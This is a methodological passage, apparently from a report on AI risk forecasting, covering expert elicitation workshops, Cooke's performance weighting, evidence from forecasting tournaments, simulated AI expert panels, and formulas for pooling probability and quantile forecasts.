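1. Experts read about the exercise, made a first estimate and noted their reasons (7.5 minutes).
2. They looked at each other's estimates and discussed them with a moderator (5 minutes).
3. They gave a revised estimate (2.5 minutes).
4. After the workshop, the researchers averaged the revised estimates.

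The experts worked in two separate groups. These are their answers for an exercise that took the fastest human team about four hours:

| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group 2 | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Average of all five | 44% | 48% |

The final 48% would replace the 25% in the model. If nothing else changed, the expected annual damage would be 1.9 times as high. It would be 2.3 times as high with Group 1's average, but only 1.3 times as high with Group 2's.

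Group 1 thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group 2 thought that the exercises were tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware involves many messy problems at once. More exercises of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, but a trial of what people can do with a model's help might.

Some of the disagreement came from how the question was worded. Experts asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Researchers could measure this effect by showing half of the panel the exercises in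 a different order.

In their later method paper, Murray and colleagues say a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. They also ask experts to infer from this what else the model could do. It would help to specify just as clearly what experts should assume about the rest of the world, such as whether defenders have an equally good model.

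### From one parameter to fifty answers

A complete model needs many more answers. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part answered questions about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten parameters at five capability levels, using the four-step question for each of the 50 estimates. The experts completed two rounds separately online, with a group discussion led by superforecasters in between. SaferAI says that such a process takes weeks or months.

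Two experts gave odd answers. One gave a value for a parameter that was a third of the baseline without AI, which implies that access to a model would make the attackers much worse off. This was probably a mistake. The other gave the same estimate at all five levels. That could also be a mistake, but it is how someone should answer if they follow Group 2's argument to the conclusion that the benchmark is irrelevant to real attacks. An organiser who sees such a pattern should ask the expert about it before correcting or discarding anything.

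Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit. In a risk model that multiplies its parameters together, the quantities may therefore deserve most of the discussion time.

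Giving experts a baseline could also make them stick too closely to it. Murray and colleagues checked for this with one cybersecurity expert who was reviewing twelve baseline probabilities. They secretly replaced three of the probabilities and their rationales with false ones, and the expert objected to all three. That is reassuring about this reviewer, though the expert might have missed subtler errors.

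When an attack is split into small steps, each expert may imagine a different way of carrying out a step, and the product of their answers may describe an attack that none of them had in mind. SaferAI's model also treats some parameters as unrelated when they probably aren't. For example, more criminals would presumably try an attack that had become more likely to succeed, but the model doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. SaferAI advises against using the model's exact figures for decisions at this stage.

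### Does discussion improve accuracy or only agreement?

IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used for their study of AI risks. In Delphi, experts see each other's answers and reasons only anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Many Delphi studies continue until the answers stop changing much, and some aim for consensus. In IDEA, experts talk to each other directly between two rounds of individual estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Experts who still disagree give different numbers, which the organisers combine by a formula.

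A discussion can remove all disagreement among forecasters without making their average more accurate, as would happen if everyone moved to the group's average. Something close to this happened in Group 2, where the estimates went from 35% and 32% to 33% and 33%.

In Group 1, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from 20 points to 5. The discussions produced more agreement within each group, but the gap between the two groups' averages widened from 18 points to 25. At least one of those averages must be wrong, and an organiser who had run only one group would have seen a convincing consensus without learning that another group could reach a very different one.

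Discussion seems to be good at catching misunderstandings. For the easiest exercise, one member of Group 2 first estimated 75%, while everyone else was between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, this person said 30%. They had most likely misread the question. A Delphi summary of the group's answers might also have revealed the mistake, though perhaps not its cause.

Some evidence suggests that discussion makes experts' answers more accurate. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and co-workers in which answers improved after discussion under the IDEA protocol. SaferAI's workshops can't confirm this for AI risks, because nobody knows the true probability that a criminal group with a given model succeeds.

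Long discussions don't always produce agreement either. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament first discussed their forecasts within their own group. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for another round of debate, and finally everyone saw other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their answers after each stage, but the experts' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI still ended up about eight times the superforecasters'.

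The easiest way to find out whether discussion helps is to try it on questions that will soon have answers. In the survey about the Active Site trial, for example, the organisers could have let half of the respondents discuss their forecasts before the results came out, then compared how far each half's forecasts were from 6.6% and 5.2%.

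## Weighting experts by their measured calibration

Organisers can also use questions that will soon have answers to decide which experts to listen to. If experts A, B and C disagree about when a model will pass the dangerous-capability test, the organisers could count them equally, or they could first ask all three some other questions, check the answers, and give more weight to whoever did best. The second option is called performance weighting. Its best-known form is the classical model, a procedure for combining people's forecasts that the mathematician Roger Cooke began developing at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and the volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

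### From ten answers to a weight

Cooke's method starts with calibration questions, usually 10 to 15, about quantities in the experts' own field. The organisers know the true values, or soon will, but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning, in which 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 contained Salmonella. The answer was 200. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each calibration question, just as they do for the questions nobody can answer yet.

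Three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would find 5% of the true values in the first interval, 45% in the second, 45% in the third and 5% in the last. *Statistical accuracy* is the method's measure of how closely an expert's results match these shares. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the calculation:

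1. Find the share of true values in each interval, s₁ to s₄.
2. Compare these with the expected shares, p₁ to p₄, using I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). An empty interval adds nothing.
3. Multiply I by 2n, where n is the number of questions.
4. Find the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds the result.

That probability is a p-value. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this bad through bad luck.

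Suppose A answers ten calibration questions and the true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four intervals. Then I = 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and the p-value is about 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions. For C, the true values fall 3, 2, 2, 3, so I = 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.75. Multiplying by 20 gives 15.0, and the p-value is about 0.002. Six of the ten true values fall outside C's 90% ranges, whereas a calibrated expert would expect one.

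The score drops steeply. If one of the values in A's second interval had fallen below the 5th percentile instead, A's accuracy would have been 0.31. The score also depends on all four intervals, so a good record for 90% ranges isn't enough. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that the method counts a true value exactly equal to the median as if it were just below it. An expert whose median was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could therefore have counts of 1, 9, 0 and 0 in the four intervals, for a p-value of about 0.003.

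Informativeness uses the same kind of formula. For each question, the analyst chooses a background range, usually a little wider than the span of all the answers, and calculates Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the range that interval i covers. Narrower forecasts score higher, and doubling the score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. For the dangerous-capability test, with a background range of 0 to 130 months, A scores 0.89, B 0.19 and C 1.54. The gaps between these scores shrink on a logarithmic scale, as they do with plain widths. With a range of about 2 to 174 months, the scores are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.45.

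An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness, and experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. Some cutoff is necessary for honest answers to be the best strategy in the long run, but the theory doesn't determine where it should be. Analysts usually try each possible cutoff and keep the one that gives the combined forecast its highest score on the calibration questions.

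This is how the weights might come out, before any cutoff, if C's ranges on the calibration questions were narrow and B's were wide:

| Expert | True values in each interval | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 75% |
| B | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 25% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.3% |

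Expert C's narrow ranges do little to raise C's weight, because accuracy varies between experts by a factor of hundreds and informativeness by a factor of only four. Most cutoffs would remove C.

The method then averages the experts' probabilities using these weights. The combined chance of a pass within 24 months is 59%, compared with 64% if all three experts count equally. The chance of a pass within six months falls proportionally much further, from about 11% to 4%, because C was the only expert who thought a pass that early was at all likely. A developer who needs six months to build safeguards should ask whether C's bad record on other questions justifies dismissing the warning.

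### Why the method doesn't use the squared penalty

Nane and Cooke object to the simpler approach of weighting experts by a familiar score, because such scores can favour a badly calibrated expert. In their example, two forecasters each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% for a hundred days each. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the others. The second forecaster's probabilities are far from the observed frequencies, yet they score better, with an average squared error of about 0.09 against the first forecaster's 0.17.

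The example is less damaging than it seems. The second forecaster is on the right side of 50% on 99% of days, compared with 75% for the first, so someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be much better off with the second. An analyst who noticed the pattern could also correct the percentages. The objection is stronger when someone uses the percentages uncorrected, for example by multiplying them together in a risk model.

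Nane and Cooke give an example with coin tosses. A forecaster who gives every toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total penalty for 100 heads in a row as for 50 heads and 50 tails. After 100 heads, the forecasts taken together were very probably wrong. Statistical accuracy can reveal this because it is calculated over the whole set of tosses, whereas a score added up toss by toss can't.

### Forty-nine studies

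Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies done since 2006 in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. Only about a quarter of the experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, the threshold for passing at the 5% level.

The researchers seldom had outcomes for the forecasts that the studies were for, so they tested performance weighting by cross-validation on the calibration questions. In a study with ten calibration questions, they calculated the weights from eight, used those weights to combine the experts' answers to the other two, and scored the result. They did this for all 45 ways of choosing the two questions and averaged the scores. Then they did the same with equal weights.

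Performance weighting had a higher product of accuracy and informativeness than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least this well about once in 5.5 million tries. Its accuracy score was lower, though, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting (a perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5). Performance weighting scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower. In an earlier analysis of 33 of these studies, it about doubled informativeness when the weights were based on at least half of the questions.

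Whether that is a good trade depends on the user. An investor might accept slightly worse calibration for a range half as wide. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by an early pass might choose equal weights instead.

Performance weighting improved the central forecast only slightly. The median of the equally weighted combination typically missed the true value by about 13% more than the median of the performance-weighted combination.

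Some sceptics suspected that the experts' scores differed only because of luck, tiredness or the particular questions asked. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the panel's answers to each question among its members, then scored the resulting imaginary experts. They repeated this 1,000 times for each study. If no one on the panel was consistently better than anyone else, the real panel's scores should look like those of a typical shuffled panel.

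The average accuracy of the real experts was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 of the 49 studies, and above the 95th percentile in 20, when chance would produce two or three. Shuffling mixes good and bad answers together, so it removes both the excellent experts and the terrible ones. The real panels' lowest scores were even harder to reproduce by shuffling than their highest. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the experts were interchangeable in perhaps a fifth of the studies.

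This is convincing evidence that some people are better than others at a whole set of questions. But everyone answered the set in one study, so the test can't tell lasting skill from something that affects a person for a whole session. An expert who was tired throughout, or who misunderstood what a 5th percentile is, would also do consistently badly. (An organiser might want to give that expert less weight anyway, or better still, explain percentiles again.)

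### The dispute over the evidence

Early support for performance weighting came from scoring the weights on the same questions that had produced them, which makes any method look better than it is. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested it on other questions by leaving out one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights and checking the combined forecast against the omitted answer. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied the same test to more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting with 28 studies but not with 40.

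Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that testing by leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the weighted forecast is then tested on that same question.

They illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. Their records are equally good, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined forecast becomes 68% heads and gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. Likewise, leaving out a head gives that head only a 32% chance. Over ten tosses, the test makes the combined forecast look about 100 times worse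 than it was.

The reply seems right, though the example is extreme. The bias remains when the researchers leave out two questions in ten, as in the later test of 49 studies. But it makes performance weighting look worse, so it can't explain that method's 42 wins.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and co-workers, using a score that Cooke designed. Hemming and colleagues tested the method independently. In their study, 58 people in eight groups answered 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Only 23 passed at the 5% level. Performance weighting made the groups' forecasts narrower, by about 10% of the background range, but no more accurate. Even this gain may be overstated, because the study scored the weights on the same questions that had produced them. The researchers conclude that performance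 weighting does not guarantee improvement.

In one of the 33 earlier studies, performance weighting scored 0.61 on the full set of ten questions, and equal weighting scored 0.36. But on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, performance weighting scored less than half as well as equal weighting.

Critics also worry that ten or so questions are too few, because the chi-square calculation is only approximate for such small numbers. A's 1, 4, 4, 1 is as close to the ideal as any result can be, so its exact p-value is 100%, but the approximation gives 83%. Nane and Cooke accept that the approximation is poor and that the method can detect only large differences between experts, but say that studies usually find large differences.

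The weights can be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, so dropping three questions could change which one person determined the forecast. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

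In that study, where the true value fell in a forecast also depended far more on the question than on the expert. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained 2%. This means the experts tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. On two of the sixteen, the true value was near or above almost everyone's 95th percentile. An expert who happens to get several such questions can fail without being any worse than the rest of the field. The 2% doesn't mean that the experts were equally good, because A and C would both average out at the middle of their own ranges even though C's ranges are far too narrow.

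The last complaint is that the method often relies on only one or two experts. In 12 of the 33 earlier studies, the best weighting gave one expert all the weight. Cooke replies that the method helps most in these cases. Across the 49 studies, the performance-weighted score was typically 2.0 times the equal-weighted score when one expert got all the weight, and 1.4 times otherwise. The gain was also much larger when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5.

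That is a good answer about accuracy, but it is less help to a government that would have to defend an AI rule based on one anonymous person's forecast, especially if three different calibration questions would have picked someone else. Reporting the performance-weighted and equally weighted forecasts side by side would at least show how much depends on that person.

### Calibration questions about AI

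A good calibration question draws on the same knowledge as the question of interest and has the same format. Hemming and colleagues add that it should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that nobody could form a judgement. They prefer predictions to questions about the past, and recommend that at least two people who know the field review each question. They struggled to find enough questions about the Great Barrier Reef with answers due in three to six months. Finding such questions should be much easier for AI, because developers and evaluators publish results so often.

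| Source | Possible question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | What will METR's record time horizon be in four months? | Reflects the general pace of AI |
| Laboratory trial | What share of novices will complete the tasks with a language model's help? | Few trials, with small samples |
| Capability evaluation | What will the median cost of a successful run on a new cyber range be? | Staff at the developer may already know |
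| Real-world data | How many critical software flaws will a given company patch next quarter? | Only loosely related to a model's abilities |

Organisers can sometimes score experts immediately because, as Cooke and colleagues note, suitable measurements often exist already but are unpublished. For example, the UK AI Security Institute published its results 18 days after its last run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. In that time, it could have asked outside experts for percentiles of the median cost and scored their answers at once. An evaluator could routinely hold each result back for a week to score experts this way.

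Costs, hours and task lengths suit the method better than counts of successes. When the answer is often zero, many experts give zero as both their 5th percentile and their median, which leaves at least one of the four intervals with no width. Hemming and colleagues had to replace zeros with tiny numbers and recommend avoiding such questions.

A bigger problem is that the answers to ten questions about AI progress may be so correlated that they test an expert little more than one question would. If AI advances faster than expected, most benchmark scores will be higher than expected. An expert who was slightly pessimistic about AI progress would then look badly calibrated, while one who was slightly too optimistic would look very well calibrated. A better set would include quantities that don't depend on the pace of AI. In the Active Site trial, for example, the success rate of novices who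 had only the internet depended on how hard laboratory work is for beginners, which also matters for forecasts of harm.

Experts forecasting a capability threshold can reasonably be tested on predicting benchmark results. Forecasts of harm also require knowledge of criminals, defenders and governments, and a good record of predicting benchmark results is weak evidence of that knowledge. Nobody knows how much calibration questions can differ from the question being forecast before the weights become useless. Hemming and colleagues list this as a topic for future research.

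LEAP could try performance weighting without asking its panel any extra questions, since the panel makes forecasts every month and many of them resolve. The weighting formula would need a small change to work with quartiles, because 25% of the true values should fall in each of a calibrated expert's four intervals. But quartiles can't show how well an expert judges the chance of early arrival.

### Did AI experts deserve more weight than superforecasters?

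The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a rough test. In 2022 its participants forecast several AI results that were known by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
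| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the four results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they clearly weren't independent tests. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts by a factor of about three. If they had been independent, the ratios would have multiplied to about 65, which would have justified giving the experts nearly all the weight.

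Even that may give domain experts too much credit. On climate technology, they were further from the truth than superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists expect quick progress in whatever technology they work on, and AI happened to be the field where progress was quick. The four AI results are not enough to tell this apart from real insight.

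Across all 38 resolved questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on a typical individual by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing the right group. For AI capabilities over the next few years, the results support giving AI experts somewhat more weight, perhaps twice as much, but not ignoring superforecasters.

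Weighting forecasters by short-term accuracy would do little to settle the disagreement about extinction risk. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters held much the same range of views as the least accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Organisers could include forecasts from a trend line and from AI systems alongside those of the panel, and weight each by how well it does on the calibration questions.

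### AI systems as respondents

A panel of language models is much cheaper than a panel of people, and it can answer again whenever the evidence changes. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built such panels for questions about AI and cyberattacks. They told one language model to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst. The simulated specialists then went through Delphi rounds, and another copy of the model wrote the summaries.

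Most quantities in a risk model have no known true value, so the researchers first tested the panels on benchmark results. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cyber benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing rate in a single round. On three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' mean rate.

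When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation became negative on two of the benchmarks. The panels had been relying on their knowledge of which AI models are strong. That knowledge is legitimate, but filling a gap among 20 known results is much easier than forecasting what a new model will do. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and questions about dangerous-capability thresholds nearly always concern such an agent.

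The researchers also used simulated panels to repeat SaferAI's workshop on AI and malware. The two human groups in the workshop had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5.0 points of Group 1, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed from Group 1 by 12.8 points. Agreement with Group 1 doesn't prove accuracy, since nobody knows which group was right. On SaferAI's larger set of ransomware questions, the simulated panels agreed well with the experts about probabilities but less well about numbers of attackers and attacks, where the experts had disagreed most with each other.

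One disagreement exposed a badly worded question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated specialists in each panel started by multiplying the two numbers. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Testing a questionnaire on a simulated panel before giving it to experts may currently be the safest use of these systems.

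The simulated specialists' statements about uncertainty are much less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Disagreement within a panel isn't a good guide to uncertainty either. Two specialists simulated by the same AI model differed by an average of 2.4 points before seeing the summary and 0.5 points afterwards. The same specialist simulated by two different AI models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Five personas on one model should therefore share one expert's weight, because they are closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five.

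AI systems have also improved quickly at forecasting real events. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead fell to 0.26 points that summer, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked individual people and bots together.

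The summer results also support weighting by performance. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points per question. In the spring round, though, Metaculus chose its bot team from the top of the final leaderboard. Choosing bots after the results are known overstates their skill, because some of them were lucky. Weights based on earlier questions might have produced a smaller advantage.

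The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). *The copier line*, a critique of that test, points out that some of its questions show forecasters the current price in a prediction market. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters is less impressive if copying the price would have worked as well. Most questions about dangerous capabilities have no such price.

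The questions in these contests usually resolve within months. A typical one from Metaculus's spring round asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The contests show that AI systems belong on a panel about near-term capabilities, but they provide little evidence of how well those systems would forecast harm in 2030. The fair way to set an AI system's weight is to give it the same calibration questions as the human experts. Unlike the human experts, AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, which would largely remove the problem of small samples. The questions would have to be new, because a system that had seen the answers in its training data would get more weight than its forecasting skill justified.

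## Combining several experts' answers

Weights determine how much each respondent counts, but the organisers still need a formula to combine the answers, and their choice can change the result a great deal. If experts A, B and C count equally, their combined estimate of the chance of a pass on the dangerous-capability test within six months can be anything from 3% to 11%, depending on the formula.

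### Four formulas

Suppose n experts have equal weight. Expert i assigns probability pᵢ to an event and gives Qᵢ(τ) as the quantile at level τ (τ = 0.05 for the 5th percentile).

- *Probability averaging* takes the mean of the probabilities: p = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. Statisticians call this the linear pool.
- *Quantile averaging* takes the mean of the values at each level: Q(τ) = (Q₁(τ) + … + Qₙ(τ))/n.
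- The *median* is the middle answer, or the mean of the middle two. It works for probabilities and for quantiles.
- The *geometric mean of odds* turns each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root: o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). The combined probability is o/(1 + o).

Quantile averaging is very easy because it only needs every expert to give answers for the same quantiles. According to Cooke and colleagues, people usually do it without realising that they have chosen a method. Probability averaging and the geometric mean of odds need every expert's probability for the same event. Fixed-value questions and bins supply these probabilities directly. If the experts gave quantiles, an analyst first has to fit a curve to each expert's answers and read the probability off it.

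Some combinations of format and formula don't work. If A, B and C had used the five bins from earlier, the median answers for the bins would add up to only about 85%. Murphy and colleagues avoid this problem in LEAP by reporting averages instead of medians when panelists divide 100% among several scenarios. Quantile averaging fails if any panelist, like expert E, has no 95th percentile because they think the event may never happen, but probability averaging still works in that case.

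### The chance of a pass within six months

Lognormal curves, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale of time, can link each expert's 5th and 50th percentiles. They put the chance of a pass within six months at 5% for A, 0.4% for B and 27% for C. The table also shows two other deadlines. (The 24-month figures use the 95th percentiles as well.)

| | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
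| Expert A | 0.4% | 5% | 69% |
| Expert B | 0.01% | 0.4% | 27% |
| Expert C | 5% | 27% | 95% |
| Probability averaging | 1.8% | 11% | 64% |
| Median | 0.4% | 5% | 69% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.3% | 4% | 71% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.2% | 3% | 58% |

The mean of the three probabilities of a pass before month 6 is about 11%. The corresponding odds are roughly 0.053, 0.0037 and 0.373. Their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product (0.000072), is 0.042, or a probability of 4%. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the three 5th percentiles (6, 12 and 3 months), which is 7 months. This gives a 5% chance of a pass before month 7 and about a 3% chance before month 6.

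The formulas differ most in the tail because the experts' probabilities differ by the largest ratios there. C's probability is 3.5 times B's at 24 months, about 74 times at six months and about 500 times at three months. The highest combined figure is 1.2 times the lowest at 24 months, nearly four times at six months and ten times at three months.

The highest forecast dominates the probability average. C's 27% contributes 9 percentage points to the six-month average, so the average can't fall below 9% whatever A and B say. The geometric mean of odds works with ratios, so B's very low forecast lowers it about as much as C's high forecast raises it. The median is A's forecast, however far B and C are from it. Quantile averaging works in months, and B's 5th percentile is six months later than A's while C's is only three months earlier, so B shifts the average more than C does.

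Suppose B lowers the six-month forecast from 0.4% to one in a million. The average and the median hardly move, but the geometric mean drops from 4% to 0.3%. If B enters 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others enter. This is a serious weakness for questions about catastrophes, because some forecasters enter exactly 0%. If C instead raises the forecast from 27% to 50%, the average rises to about 18% and the median stays at 5%.

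The choice of fitted curve also affects some formulas more than others. If the analyst instead spreads probability evenly between the quantiles (and from zero to the 5th percentile), the same answers from B give a 2.5% chance of a pass within six months, up from 0.4%. The average rises only from 11% to 12%, but the geometric mean rises from 4% to 7%. Quantile averaging has a different problem, because its result depends on the scale. If the analyst averages the logarithms of the dates instead of the dates themselves, the combined 5th percentile is 6 months instead of 7, and the chance of a pass within six months is 5% instead of 3%.

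The formula should depend on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, but the post argues for the plain average, 5.5%. If each expert is equally likely to have the right view of the world, the plain average follows from the laws of probability (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%). It is also the right input for calculating expected deaths. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts see the same evidence and each tends to be, say, three times too high or too low. Disagreements about AI seem closer to the case where one expert has the right view, since people often disagree about how the technology works and not just about how to read a number.

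### How wide should the combined range be?

With probability averaging, the 90% range for A, B and C together runs from about 4 to 79 months. With quantile averaging it runs from 7 to 64. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains this with two results about variance, the usual measure of spread:

- variance after probability averaging = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means
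- variance after quantile averaging ≤ average of the experts' variances

When experts disagree, probability averaging produces a wider range, whereas the width of the range from quantile averaging doesn't depend on how far apart their answers are. In an extreme example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Quantile averaging gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. Probability averaging spreads the probability over both experts' ranges.

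Cooke then tested both methods on the same 49 studies used to test performance weighting, this time scoring all of each study's calibration questions.

| | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the method fails at the 5% level | 2 | 28 |
| Studies in which it fails at the 0.1% level | 1 | 15 |
| Mean statistical accuracy | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Mean informativeness | 0.49 | 1.03 |
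| Mean of accuracy × informativeness | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Quantile averaging failed in more than half of the studies, sometimes severely. In one study with six experts and 20 questions, its accuracy score was about 0.0000000002, while probability averaging scored 0.88. An organiser could not easily have predicted these failures, because the number of experts, the number of questions and the informativeness of the most confident expert were all only weakly related to how well quantile averaging did.

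Quantile averaging compares better in the last row of the table than in the others. Its forecasts were about twice as informative, so on Cooke's own combined score the two methods nearly tie on average, and quantile averaging wins in roughly a third of the studies. But for someone who needs to know how early a dangerous capability could arrive, a range's narrowness doesn't make up for missing the truth.

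Evidence from economic forecasts favors averaging quantiles instead. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show that the two methods always give the same mean, but quantile averaging always gives the narrower distribution. They compared the methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which polls American economists. Quantile averaging did better whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

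Han and Budescu (2019) also found a favourable result in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 accounting students forecast the prices of 40 stocks. Ideally, 90% ranges would contain the actual price for 36 of the 40 stocks. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends of the students' ranges gave combined ranges that came within one stock of this target, and taking the median of each end gave exactly 36.

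These results probably conflict because experts' errors cancel out in some cases and not in others. Quantile averaging moves the centre of the range but leaves its width about the same. If some experts are too high and others too low, the new centre is closer to the truth, so a range that was too narrow for one expert may be wide enough for the group. If everyone is wrong in the same direction, the centre doesn't improve and the combined range is as overconfident as the individual ones. In the ice-sheet study that Cooke and colleagues examined, experts tended to miss on the same questions. Forecasters of AI capabilities have also mostly erred in the same direction, expecting slower progress than occurred, so quantile averaging is risky for AI forecasts, at least when the lower tail matters.

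Cooke does recommend quantile averaging when an analyst has forecasts for two different quantities and needs one for a quantity in between. For example, experts might estimate how widely a plume of pollution has spread 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, when the analyst needs the figure for 15. Averaging the probabilities could make the forecast for 15 kilometres less certain than the one for 20, which makes no sense. The same recommendation would apply if an analyst had forecasts of harm for two levels of AI capability and needed one for a level in between.

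### Underconfident averages and extremizing

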